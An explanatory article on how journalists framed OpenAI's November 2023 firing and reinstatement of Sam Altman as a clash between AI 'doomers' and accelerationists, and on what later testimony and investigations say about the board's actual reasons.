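# How journalists reported the OpenAI board crisis as doomers against accelerationists

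## The firing of Sam Altman and what the two labels meant

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said very little about why. Within five days almost all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had lost their seats. Many news outlets explained the episode as a fight between "doomers", who think that advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want AI developed faster and with few limits. In this account, doomers on the board tried and failed to stop an accelerationist.

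### Five days in November

The board voted to fire Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday, writing that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The board gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated and mentioned no dispute about safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his role as board chairman but was supposed to stay on as an employee. He and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

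Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, also wanted to rehire Altman. Mathews (2023) reported in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* that the talks collapsed late on Sunday. The directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too and apologised publicly. At midday on Tuesday a photo caption in an article by Aspan (2023) for the magazine Fortune still described Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as Altman's "new employer", but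 by Wednesday 22 November Altman had a deal to run OpenAI again. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and one member of the old board, Adam D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct.

### Why four directors could dismiss him

Unlike directors at most companies of its size, OpenAI's directors did not have to answer to shareholders when they fired a successful chief executive, because OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. Its founders thought they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, with fairly little money. By 2019 they knew they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which a charity could hardly raise.

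OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) called it "capped-profit" because the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of its mission, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

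The Charter also states, in a line that Fortune (2023) quoted that week, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest. Legally, though, the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on Columbia Law School's blog, explained. Either way, Microsoft and the venture capital firms had bought a share of the profits but no seat on the board.

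Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving a board of six, which was very small for a company that investors valued at about $80 billion. The board decided by majority, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out, so any four directors could act, and the bylaws let them remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting. Altman and Brockman held two of the seats. The four directors who dismissed Altman held the rest: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

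The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little control over what happened next. OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, and Mathews quoted a colleague who thought this dependence effectively handed Microsoft control, regardless of the governance documents. The staff could walk out, and they also had a financial motive to oppose the firing, since it endangered a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. The board's weak position can be explained without any doctrine about the future of AI.

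OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors. Altman is back on the nonprofit's board, and D'Angelo is the only one of the four who remains on it.

### Doomers, decels and effective altruists

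"Doomer" is slang for a person who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Researchers who share the worry use the more neutral term "existential risk", which means the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is broader because it also covers people who want to slow technology down but don't expect it to kill anyone. Some journalists used "boomer" as a rhyming opposite to "doomer", for someone of any age who expects great things of AI and wants them soon. In other articles, the term for such a person was "accelerationist".

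People called "doomers" disagree about what to do. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both camps, noted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a ban on AI research, while others asked for a pause. The best-known request for a pause was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop work for at least six months on any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

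News articles often treated doomers and effective altruists as the same people. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. It took shape around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, and its members later took up animal welfare and the distant future. The interest in AI comes from the concern with the distant future. Effective altruists who hold this concern argue that if humanity survives the next century, it may spread through space and last for a very long time, so most of the people who could ever live would live far in the future. An event that ended humanity would prevent all of those lives. They argue that AGI could be such an event, so a small reduction in that risk may do more good than almost anything else.

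Torres calls people who reason this way longtermists and thinks the press should have done so too, since many effective altruists take little interest in AGI. A director's ties to effective altruist circles suggest some of that director's likely concerns, but they do not establish a belief in doom, let alone a motive for a particular vote. The effective altruist label also had bad associations in November 2023 because Sam Bankman-Fried, perhaps the most famous effective altruist, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed a year earlier.

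### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance without restraint. It is only one of the views that newspapers loosely call accelerationism. The movement began on Twitter in May 2022 with a post from Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous account whose owner Forbes identified in December 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name made fun of effective altruism (EA). "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in an online conversation in early 2023, which a listener wrote down as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

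The joke had a theory behind it, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, set out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy, which they regard as a kind of intelligence, does it better still. A growing technological civilisation therefore follows what they call the "will of the universe".

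The two authors base their case against regulation on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They argue that regulators slow adaptation by reducing variety. They also say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and they expect that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

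Both steps are open to objection. Fisher's theorem is about heritable differences under natural selection, so applying it to companies and laws requires a further argument. Torres makes the more basic complaint that e/acc's founders derive what people ought to do from what the universe does. Even if the universe does tend towards entropy, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to speed that up.

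The position of e/acc's founders on safety was less absolute than their slogans. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova quotes bayeslord saying that e/acc does not oppose work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The founders rejected fear as the main guide to policy.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which held shares in OpenAI, brought the movement to investors' attention. In the diyhpl.us transcript he calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and says that the trouble since the 1970s has been too little growth rather than too much change. Jezos replies "Nailed it" when Andreessen asks whether that counts as e/acc.

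On 16 October 2023, a month before the firing, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a statement of accelerationist beliefs. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, so any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". His list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people, includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", although many people who work on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as bias and surveillance, have little interest in talk of extinction. Jezos and bayeslord come first on his list of "patron saints".

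On 6 November, eleven days before Altman lost his job, hundreds of people danced at an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die", the New York Times columnist Roose wrote in *The Automation Race*. Reporters who needed a second camp to contrast with the worriers on OpenAI's board could easily find a colourful one in e/acc.

### Two unequal labels

Members of e/acc chose their own name, and supporters such as Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. "Doomer" came mostly from opponents of the people it described. Roose introduces "decels" and "doomers" as the words e/acc's members used for people they scorned, and Torres says that accelerationists "denigrate" the cautious with these words. But Torres also writes of "prominent AI doomers" without irony, and some of the people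 the word describes have accepted it.

Journalists could often establish that someone belonged to e/acc by reading that person's profile, but when they called someone a doomer, they were usually inferring it from the person's friends, employer or funding, or repeating an opponent's description.

The label "accelerationist" raises the same difficulty when it is applied to Altman as well as to e/acc. He had once joked to Jezos online that "you cannot out-accelerate me", but he had also told the United States Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with government to prevent harm from AI, which is not an e/acc position.

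### How a frame works

Communication researchers would call the two-camp account a frame, meaning a choice of which facts to stress. The standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), gives a frame four functions: defining a problem, naming its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels for it, judged the rebels to be godless aggressors, and implied that American support for the other side was the natural response. One sentence can perform several of these functions, and a frame need not include all four.

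A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 percent chose the first programme over a gamble when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. A single word can also come to express a frame, and once that word is standard, a speaker who prefers another risks sounding odd or evasive. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it.

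The doomers-against-accelerationists story is an example of the conflict frame, in which journalists emphasise a clash between people, groups or institutions to hold an audience's interest. Semetko and Valkenburg's *Framing European Politics* (2000) measured how common this frame was in 2,663 Dutch newspaper and television stories from the weeks around a European summit in 1997. Coders answered yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it reflected disagreement between parties, individuals or groups. Conflict was the second most common of five frames, after responsibility for a problem, and serious outlets used it more than sensational ones. Dutch political news differs from coverage of Silicon Valley, but the finding is a reason not to attribute the frame to tabloid habits. Semetko and Valkenburg also repeat a complaint from earlier work that such coverage often reduces a complicated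 argument about substance to a simple quarrel.

Entman's four functions all appear in this invented example of two-camp reporting: "Doomers on OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman for moving too fast, and it took a staff revolt to undo the damage." The problem is that a company has lost its leader, and the cause is the directors' fear of AI. The judgement is in the words "doomers" and "damage", and the remedy is to reinstate Altman.

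Another invented sentence could describe the same week: "Four directors fired a chief executive who, they said, had not been candid with them, and three of them lost their seats when staff and investors took his side." In this version, the problem is a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it, the cause is his conduct, and the obvious remedy is stronger oversight. This version doesn't mention AI, while the first sentence leaves out the only reason the board had given in public.

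## What news articles said in November and December 2023

Most reporters were more careful than the first of those invented sentences. On Saturday 18 November, the day after OpenAI announced the firing, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) wrote in Fortune's *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* that the exact cause was unclear. They offered "one leading early theory", that OpenAI's nonprofit origins conflicted with its commercial success and that this conflict overlapped with an industry split between "accelerationists" and "doomers". By Sunday afternoon, Lichtenberg (2023) sounded more certain in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Lichtenberg acknowledged that the public still didn't know exactly why the board had acted, but described the tension between the camps as part of OpenAI's structure "before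 exploding this past week".

Other publications ran related stories that weekend. Cade Metz of the New York Times, whose report the Deccan Herald reprinted, wrote of a "longtime rift" between people who saw AI as a huge business opportunity and people who feared moving too fast. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* set "doomers" against "boomers". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic, for which they interviewed ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). Wired published *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* on 22 November. On 30 November, Mathew Ingram reviewed the affair in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023).

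| Article | Labels | Worried side | Fast side | Cause given | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg and Ivanova, Fortune, 18 Nov | Doomers, accelerationists | Elon Musk "foremost" | Altman, Andreessen | Nonprofit mission against commercial growth | "One leading early theory" |
| Metz, New York Times (in the Deccan Herald), 18 Nov | No camp names; a "rift" | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | Altman | Fast growth against AI safety; Sutskever's diminished role | Board gave no specific reason |
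| Lichtenberg, Fortune, 19 Nov | Doomers, accelerationists | Musk | Andreessen, Altman | Worries about the harm AI might do | "Not publicly known exactly why" |
| The Economist, 19 Nov | Doomers, boomers | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Andreessen; perhaps Yann LeCun | A wider divide in Silicon Valley | Reasons "unclear"; cites rumours |
| Hao and Warzel, The Atlantic, 19 Nov | Factions, "tribes" | Sutskever | Altman, Brockman | ChatGPT's success widened old rifts | Hao, days later: "absolutely no idea" |
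| Wired, 22 Nov | Four groups, including doomers | Directors with EA links | No leader named | None settled on; a failure of governance | "Remains a mystery" |
| CJR, 30 Nov | Accelerationists; "harbingers of AI doom" | Toner, Geoffrey Hinton | LeCun, Altman | Toner and Altman at odds over speed | "According to some observers" |

### Who belonged to which camp

The articles disagreed about which side Altman was on. Lichtenberg and Ivanova put him with the accelerationists, partly because he had just told a summit in San Francisco that AI was like "the Star Trek computer I was always promised". The Economist thought he sympathised with both groups, since he called for "guardrails" while launching new products. Wired's reporters described him as "the public face of AI doomerism", because he had spent 2023 warning governments about the dangers of the technology he was building. Each description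 has some basis in what Altman said or did that year, so none of them helps much to explain why four directors voted against him.

The articles also name different leaders. In both Fortune pieces, Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, leads the doomers. The Economist has Andreessen leading the boomers and LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Meta, as an apparent sympathiser. Ingram puts LeCun at the head of the accelerationists for arguing that other people overstate the dangers of AI, which is a view about risk and only indirectly about speed. None of these three men had a vote on OpenAI's board. Naming them gave readers some information about a general argument over AI, but didn't explain how Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever reached their decision.

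When Wired's reporters described reactions to Altman's return, they listed four groups: doomers, transhumanists who expect the technology to hasten a utopia, believers in freewheeling markets, and people who want tight regulation of large technology companies. The last group could welcome strict rules without expecting extinction, so they don't clearly belong with either the doomers or the accelerationists.

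Reporters also differed on how many of the directors who voted to remove Altman had links to effective altruism. Metz wrote that McCauley and Toner had ties to the movement and that Sutskever was "increasingly aligned with those beliefs". The Wired article first mentions two directors associated with effective altruism, both of whom lost their seats. It later says that all three independent directors had connections to the movement, and the third must be D'Angelo, who kept his seat. A longer New York Times investigation from December, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, describes only Toner as "part of the effective altruist community". Depending on the article, directors linked to effective altruism cast one, two or three of the four votes. Even the highest count leaves out Sutskever, whose vote the motion needed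 to pass.

### The Economist's commercial reading

The Economist also explained the wider split in commercial terms. It described the doomers as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, well-funded early leaders with closed models, which outsiders can use but cannot download or alter. The boomers were mostly smaller firms trying to catch up, and they preferred open-source models, which anyone can adapt. Strict rules might protect the leaders from these challengers.

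The article gives some reasons for suspicion. In May 2023 executives from the leading companies signed a statement that put AI's "risk of extinction" on a par with nuclear war and pandemics, but none of the companies paused its work. President Biden's executive order that autumn imposed reporting duties on makers of powerful models, which might eventually burden open-source developers. Venture capitalists on the other side had their own motive to favor open models, because the start-ups they backed could use them to catch up cheaply.

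Meta doesn't fit the pattern, as The Economist acknowledged, because it is a giant that gave its models away. Apple barely talked about AI. The commercial reading has a more serious problem explaining the firing, because Altman and the directors who dismissed him were at the same company, with the same closed models and the same lead over competitors. By The Economist's commercial test, they were all doomers. The reading may help explain why Andreessen and LeCun disliked calls for regulation, but it doesn't explain a fight inside OpenAI.

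### How the account spread

OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public, according to the investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. When about 15 executives demanded details on Friday afternoon, the directors said Altman had lied to the board but that they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons. The only official explanation journalists had was one phrase about candour.

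Accelerationists were quick to blame the firing on doomers and effective altruists. Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" on Friday evening. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. The Beff Jezos account wrote "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." about effective altruists and doomers, and advised followers to keep their own boards "e/acc-friendly". Lichtenberg quoted both accounts in Fortune on Sunday. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". Read quoted his post in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* to show how quickly people had fitted the firing to existing labels. These posts contained no evidence about what the directors had discussed.

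The story also came partly from journalists' sources. A person with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to sell products and how to reduce harm. Current and former OpenAI employees had told Roose that the company's two leaders sometimes pushed new products too hard. Lichtenberg and Ivanova cited both reports on Saturday. Reporters had some evidence of a dispute about speed inside one company. Online partisans added the idea that the two sides belonged to rival movements, one of which had planned the whole thing.

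Some evidence against this framing was available from the beginning. On Saturday morning OpenAI told its staff that the board had not fired Altman for malfeasance or over the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. Metz quoted this message in the same article that presented the firing as a conflict between growth and safety. Both could be true if the message meant only that nobody had broken a safety rule. But Shear, the second interim chief executive, soon denied more directly that the board had fired Altman over a specific safety disagreement.

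As the story spread, some outlets dropped the hedges. On Monday 20 November, Fortune (2023) still called the philosophical split "another possibility". The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean outlet, retold The Economist's version and named the culture war as the cause in its headline, *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*. By December, Julia Steinberg was describing the week in The Free Press as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future", with effective altruists on one side and e/acc on the other. She cited a source who said that almost all the staff who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", and concluded that "the e/accs are in control". One unnamed source is weak evidence for the beliefs of more than 700 people, particularly when many of them had shares to sell.

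Hendrix suspected that the story also suited OpenAI. If people believed that the board had panicked about rapid technical progress, they would think of the company's products as "both powerful and fearsome", which is good marketing. This suspicion doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI spread the story.

### Reporting from inside the company

Hao and Warzel had better evidence of a real division than reporters who quoted posts from X. Hao told Hendrix that some employees had joined OpenAI because they wanted to build and sell products, and others because they trusted the nonprofit to slow things down if necessary. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 pushed these groups further apart. Employees who wanted to sell products thought they had the most exciting start-up in Silicon Valley and wanted to launch more, while those who had trusted the nonprofit saw 100 million people using a tool in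 unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and took this as proof that they had been right to worry.

The division was older than both ChatGPT and e/acc. CJR, citing The Atlantic, reported that Altman had referred to "tribes" at the company in a 2019 email to staff. Since he wrote this four years before anyone needed to explain his dismissal, it is good evidence that OpenAI had factions. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the vote to dismiss him, because an organisation can have the same factions for years without firing anybody.

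Sutskever best connects the two. In passages that Read quotes from The Atlantic, he leads employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party, and at a later meeting of OpenAI's leaders he burns a wooden effigy that represents an AI with the wrong goals. He seems to have been both afraid of AGI and thrilled by it. Hao also told Hendrix that Sutskever talked about building a superintelligence that would love humanity, which most readers would not expect from a doomer.

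Readers could easily take The Atlantic's account of factions as an explanation of the firing. Willison wrote in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a blog post named after the article, that it "strongly supports the theory" that disagreements over speed and safety were behind everything. Hao was more cautious, though she thought the split had reached the leadership and that the board had acted on it. When Hendrix asked her on 22 November whether anyone knew exactly why Altman was fired, she said "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". She also didn't know whether Sutskever had led the effort to remove Altman or only delivered the message, or who was behind the leaks to the press.

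Other reporting from inside OpenAI made the split look less philosophical. Willison found the first "glimmer of an explanation" in a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should fill vacant seats. The newspaper's December investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 25 people, starts with people alarmed by AI against people who saw profit and prestige in it, but goes on to a series of more ordinary grievances:

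- In September Altman met investors in the Middle East about a chip project, and the board worried that he wasn't sharing all his plans.
- In October he promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight.
- That month Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival, for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to spur. Altman reprimanded her for it.
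- Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations differently.

Toner's paper was about safety, and the directors worried that AI could become more intelligent than people. But even a director who thought AI was harmless could have objected to a chief executive who misreported one colleague's views to another.

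### Forbes identifies Beff Jezos

Many articles about the firing had treated e/acc as one of the two main forces in AI, but hardly anyone knew who ran its best-known account, Jezos. On Friday 1 December, Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that it was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Forbes had matched details that Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon, then obtained a comparison of their voices. Deana, of the newsletter Boys Club, called this "voice forensics and web sleuthing". Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos and gave an interview. Studio Dirt reported that he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said the account's intense style was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

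Forbes wrote that, according to the voice comparison, the speaker in a Jezos recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anybody else. This number was probably a likelihood ratio, which forensic voice analysts usually calculate, rather than the odds that Verdon was Jezos. A likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the observed similarity if one person made both recordings, divided by the probability of finding it if two different people did. Bellingcat's *University of Colorado Denver Analysis* (2017) quotes very similar wording from a voice test in an earlier investigation, in which a match was "428 more likely" than any other speaker, and explains that the 428 was a likelihood ratio.

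A likelihood ratio has to be combined with the odds before anyone compared the voices:

odds after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If Forbes had known only that Jezos was one of about a million people, the odds that he was Verdon would have started at one to a million. The voice evidence would have multiplied those odds by 2,954,870, to about 3 to 1, leaving about a one in four chance of naming the wrong person. If biographical details had already narrowed the field to about a thousand people, the same voice evidence would have raised the odds to about 2,955 to 1, and the chance of a mistake would have been roughly one in 3,000.

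The biographical match therefore mattered a great deal, though the impressive figure came from the voice comparison. If the biography already suggested a French-Canadian, an analyst should compare the voice with those of other French-Canadians, because otherwise Verdon's accent would count twice. Seven digits is also far more precision than a comparison of recordings can deliver. Verdon's own confirmation was better evidence than either method. The day after the article appeared, he posted a photo of himself under his real name, according to a caption in The New Atlantis, and Fortune (2023) reported on him discussing billionaires on the Lex Fridman podcast at the end of December.

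### Whether Forbes should have named him

Forbes said it identified Jezos as Verdon because his growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest. In *Thot Police*, a post on his newsletter Pirate Wires, Mike Solana rejected this reason and accused Forbes of "doxing" Verdon, by which he meant revealing his legal name against his wishes. Solana wrote that Verdon had an early-stage start-up and some 50,000 followers, and that e/acc was a funny meme rather than a movement. He thought that Baker-White's real targets were Andreessen and Tan, and that the article was a warning to other anonymous writers not to associate with them. He also objected that she had implicitly linked Verdon to the racism of Nick Land, a philosopher of accelerationism, without citing any racist posts by Verdon.

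More broadly, Solana argued that people with unpopular opinions have often needed anonymity, as the political writers of America's founding period did, and that powerful people lose less than others when it disappears. His argument applies to influential pseudonymous writers as well as obscure ones, so evidence of Verdon's influence doesn't fully rebut it.

His claim that Verdon had very little influence is harder to defend. Andreessen had listed Jezos as a "patron saint", Tan had invested in Verdon's company, Extropic, and Fortune had quoted the account on the OpenAI crisis. In December the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of "effective acceleration" that "we can't embrace that with AI", The Free Press reported. Verdon's pseudonym also concealed a commercial interest. He was urging the world to build AI without restraint while running a company that made hardware for it,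 and readers could not take this into account until they knew his name. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding after the article came out, so the exposure did not stop investors from backing him, though this does not show that he welcomed it.

### Roose's column on e/acc

Kevin Roose's New York Times column on e/acc ran on 10 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023). Roose treated the movement as less important than Steinberg did. He called it one of the "weirder and more interesting splinter groups" of the AI boom, and described its quarrel with effective altruists as one of many "quasi-religious schisms" in San Francisco. He had first come across e/acc about a year earlier and dismissed it as a fringe novelty of bored tech workers who met online late at night. He changed his mind when investors such as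 Andreessen joined.

Roose also quoted a critic, the MIT researcher Peter S. Park, who called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Verdon declined to be interviewed, so Roose quoted him from an online conversation earlier that year. Verdon had said that friends of his who worked on powerful technologies became depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes.

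## What testimony and documents show about the board's reasons

Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman have since explained the decision under oath. None of them had done so when journalists wrote about doomers and accelerationists in 2023. The directors may have dismissed him because they thought he was building AI too fast, because they had stopped believing what he told them, or because they had stopped believing him about safety procedures in particular, such as whether a model had passed a review before its release.

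The two-camp account fits only if the board fired Altman for moving too fast. In that case it would also have fired an honest chief executive who moved as fast, whereas a board acting on distrust would have kept that person and fired a dishonest one who moved slowly. Distrust about safety procedures is harder to classify. A director who fears AGI has more reason to mind a false statement about a safety review, but a director who wants AI quickly could object to one too.

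### Shear's denial and the WilmerHale review

On 20 November 2023, his first day as interim chief executive, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was not under oath, he had joined after the vote, and he needed to calm a staff that was about to leave. Still, directors who wanted to hold back the products would probably not have accepted that condition. His opinions fit the two-camp account better, since he had said in September that he favoured slowing AI development.

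When Altman returned, he agreed to an internal investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the board's decision to a "loss of trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman". It found that the decision did not result from concerns about "product safety or security", "the pace of development", OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

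The finding on pace contradicts the two-camp account. It also counts against press reports from November 2023 that Q*, an internal project on mathematical reasoning, had alarmed the board. The wording on safety is narrower, because "product safety" suggests harm from something like ChatGPT and may not cover a director's fears about AGI. The list of causes ruled out also omits Altman's statements to the board, so a false statement to directors about a safety review could still be part of the "loss of trust".

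WilmerHale criticised both Altman and the board. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI had an interest in these findings. The lawyers reported to a special committee that included Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and the company decided what to publish. OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, but according to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the investigation had produced no written report. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding on safety and pace, and that finding suited a company that wanted to reassure its customers. Other findings are easier to believe because they were less convenient for OpenAI.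 WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement about candour had accurately given its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

### Toner's account and two books

Toner gave a much fuller explanation in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She was not under oath and was defending her own vote. She said Altman had withheld information from the board about matters including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence of lying and manipulation. Replying for OpenAI, Taylor repeated WilmerHale's conclusion that safety and the pace of development were not the reasons for Altman's firing.

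The start-up fund is unrelated to the speed of AI development. ChatGPT's release is related to it, but any director might object to being left out of such a large decision. Only Toner's complaint about safety processes directly concerns safety, and it was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about them.

Two books from May 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, trace the firing to complaints that Sutskever and Murati took to the independent directors. Hagey's book gives more detail on the safety procedures. Altman told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. He also told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where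 Altman had got that idea.

Hao reports that Sutskever told directors he didn't think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. This is better evidence for the two-camp account than anything Toner said, because fear of AGI was part of Sutskever's complaint. But he was objecting to the person in charge, and would still have objected if Altman had moved more slowly.

### Sutskever's memos and deposition

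Sutskever answered lawyers' questions under oath on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He said he had discussed Altman with the three independent directors, and that they, or D'Angelo alone, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

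Much of what the lawyers covered in the memo was about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those demands. One section, on the alleged lie to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the GPT-4 Turbo review, concerned safety procedures.

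Sutskever's memo is weak evidence of what Altman did. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon or to several other people who could have confirmed the stories. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is much better evidence of the directors' motives, because they could act on a complaint whether or not it was accurate.

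He had conflicting interests. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and announced a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

Accounts of Sutskever's evidence differ on its length and timing. The New Yorker described about 70 pages of material that Sutskever and others had compiled, compared with the 52 pages in the deposition. The larger figure may include the memo about Brockman, though that is a guess. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described a year of collecting evidence. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. His wish to remove Altman dated from around ChatGPT's release, long before the quarrels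 of October 2023.

### The New Yorker investigation

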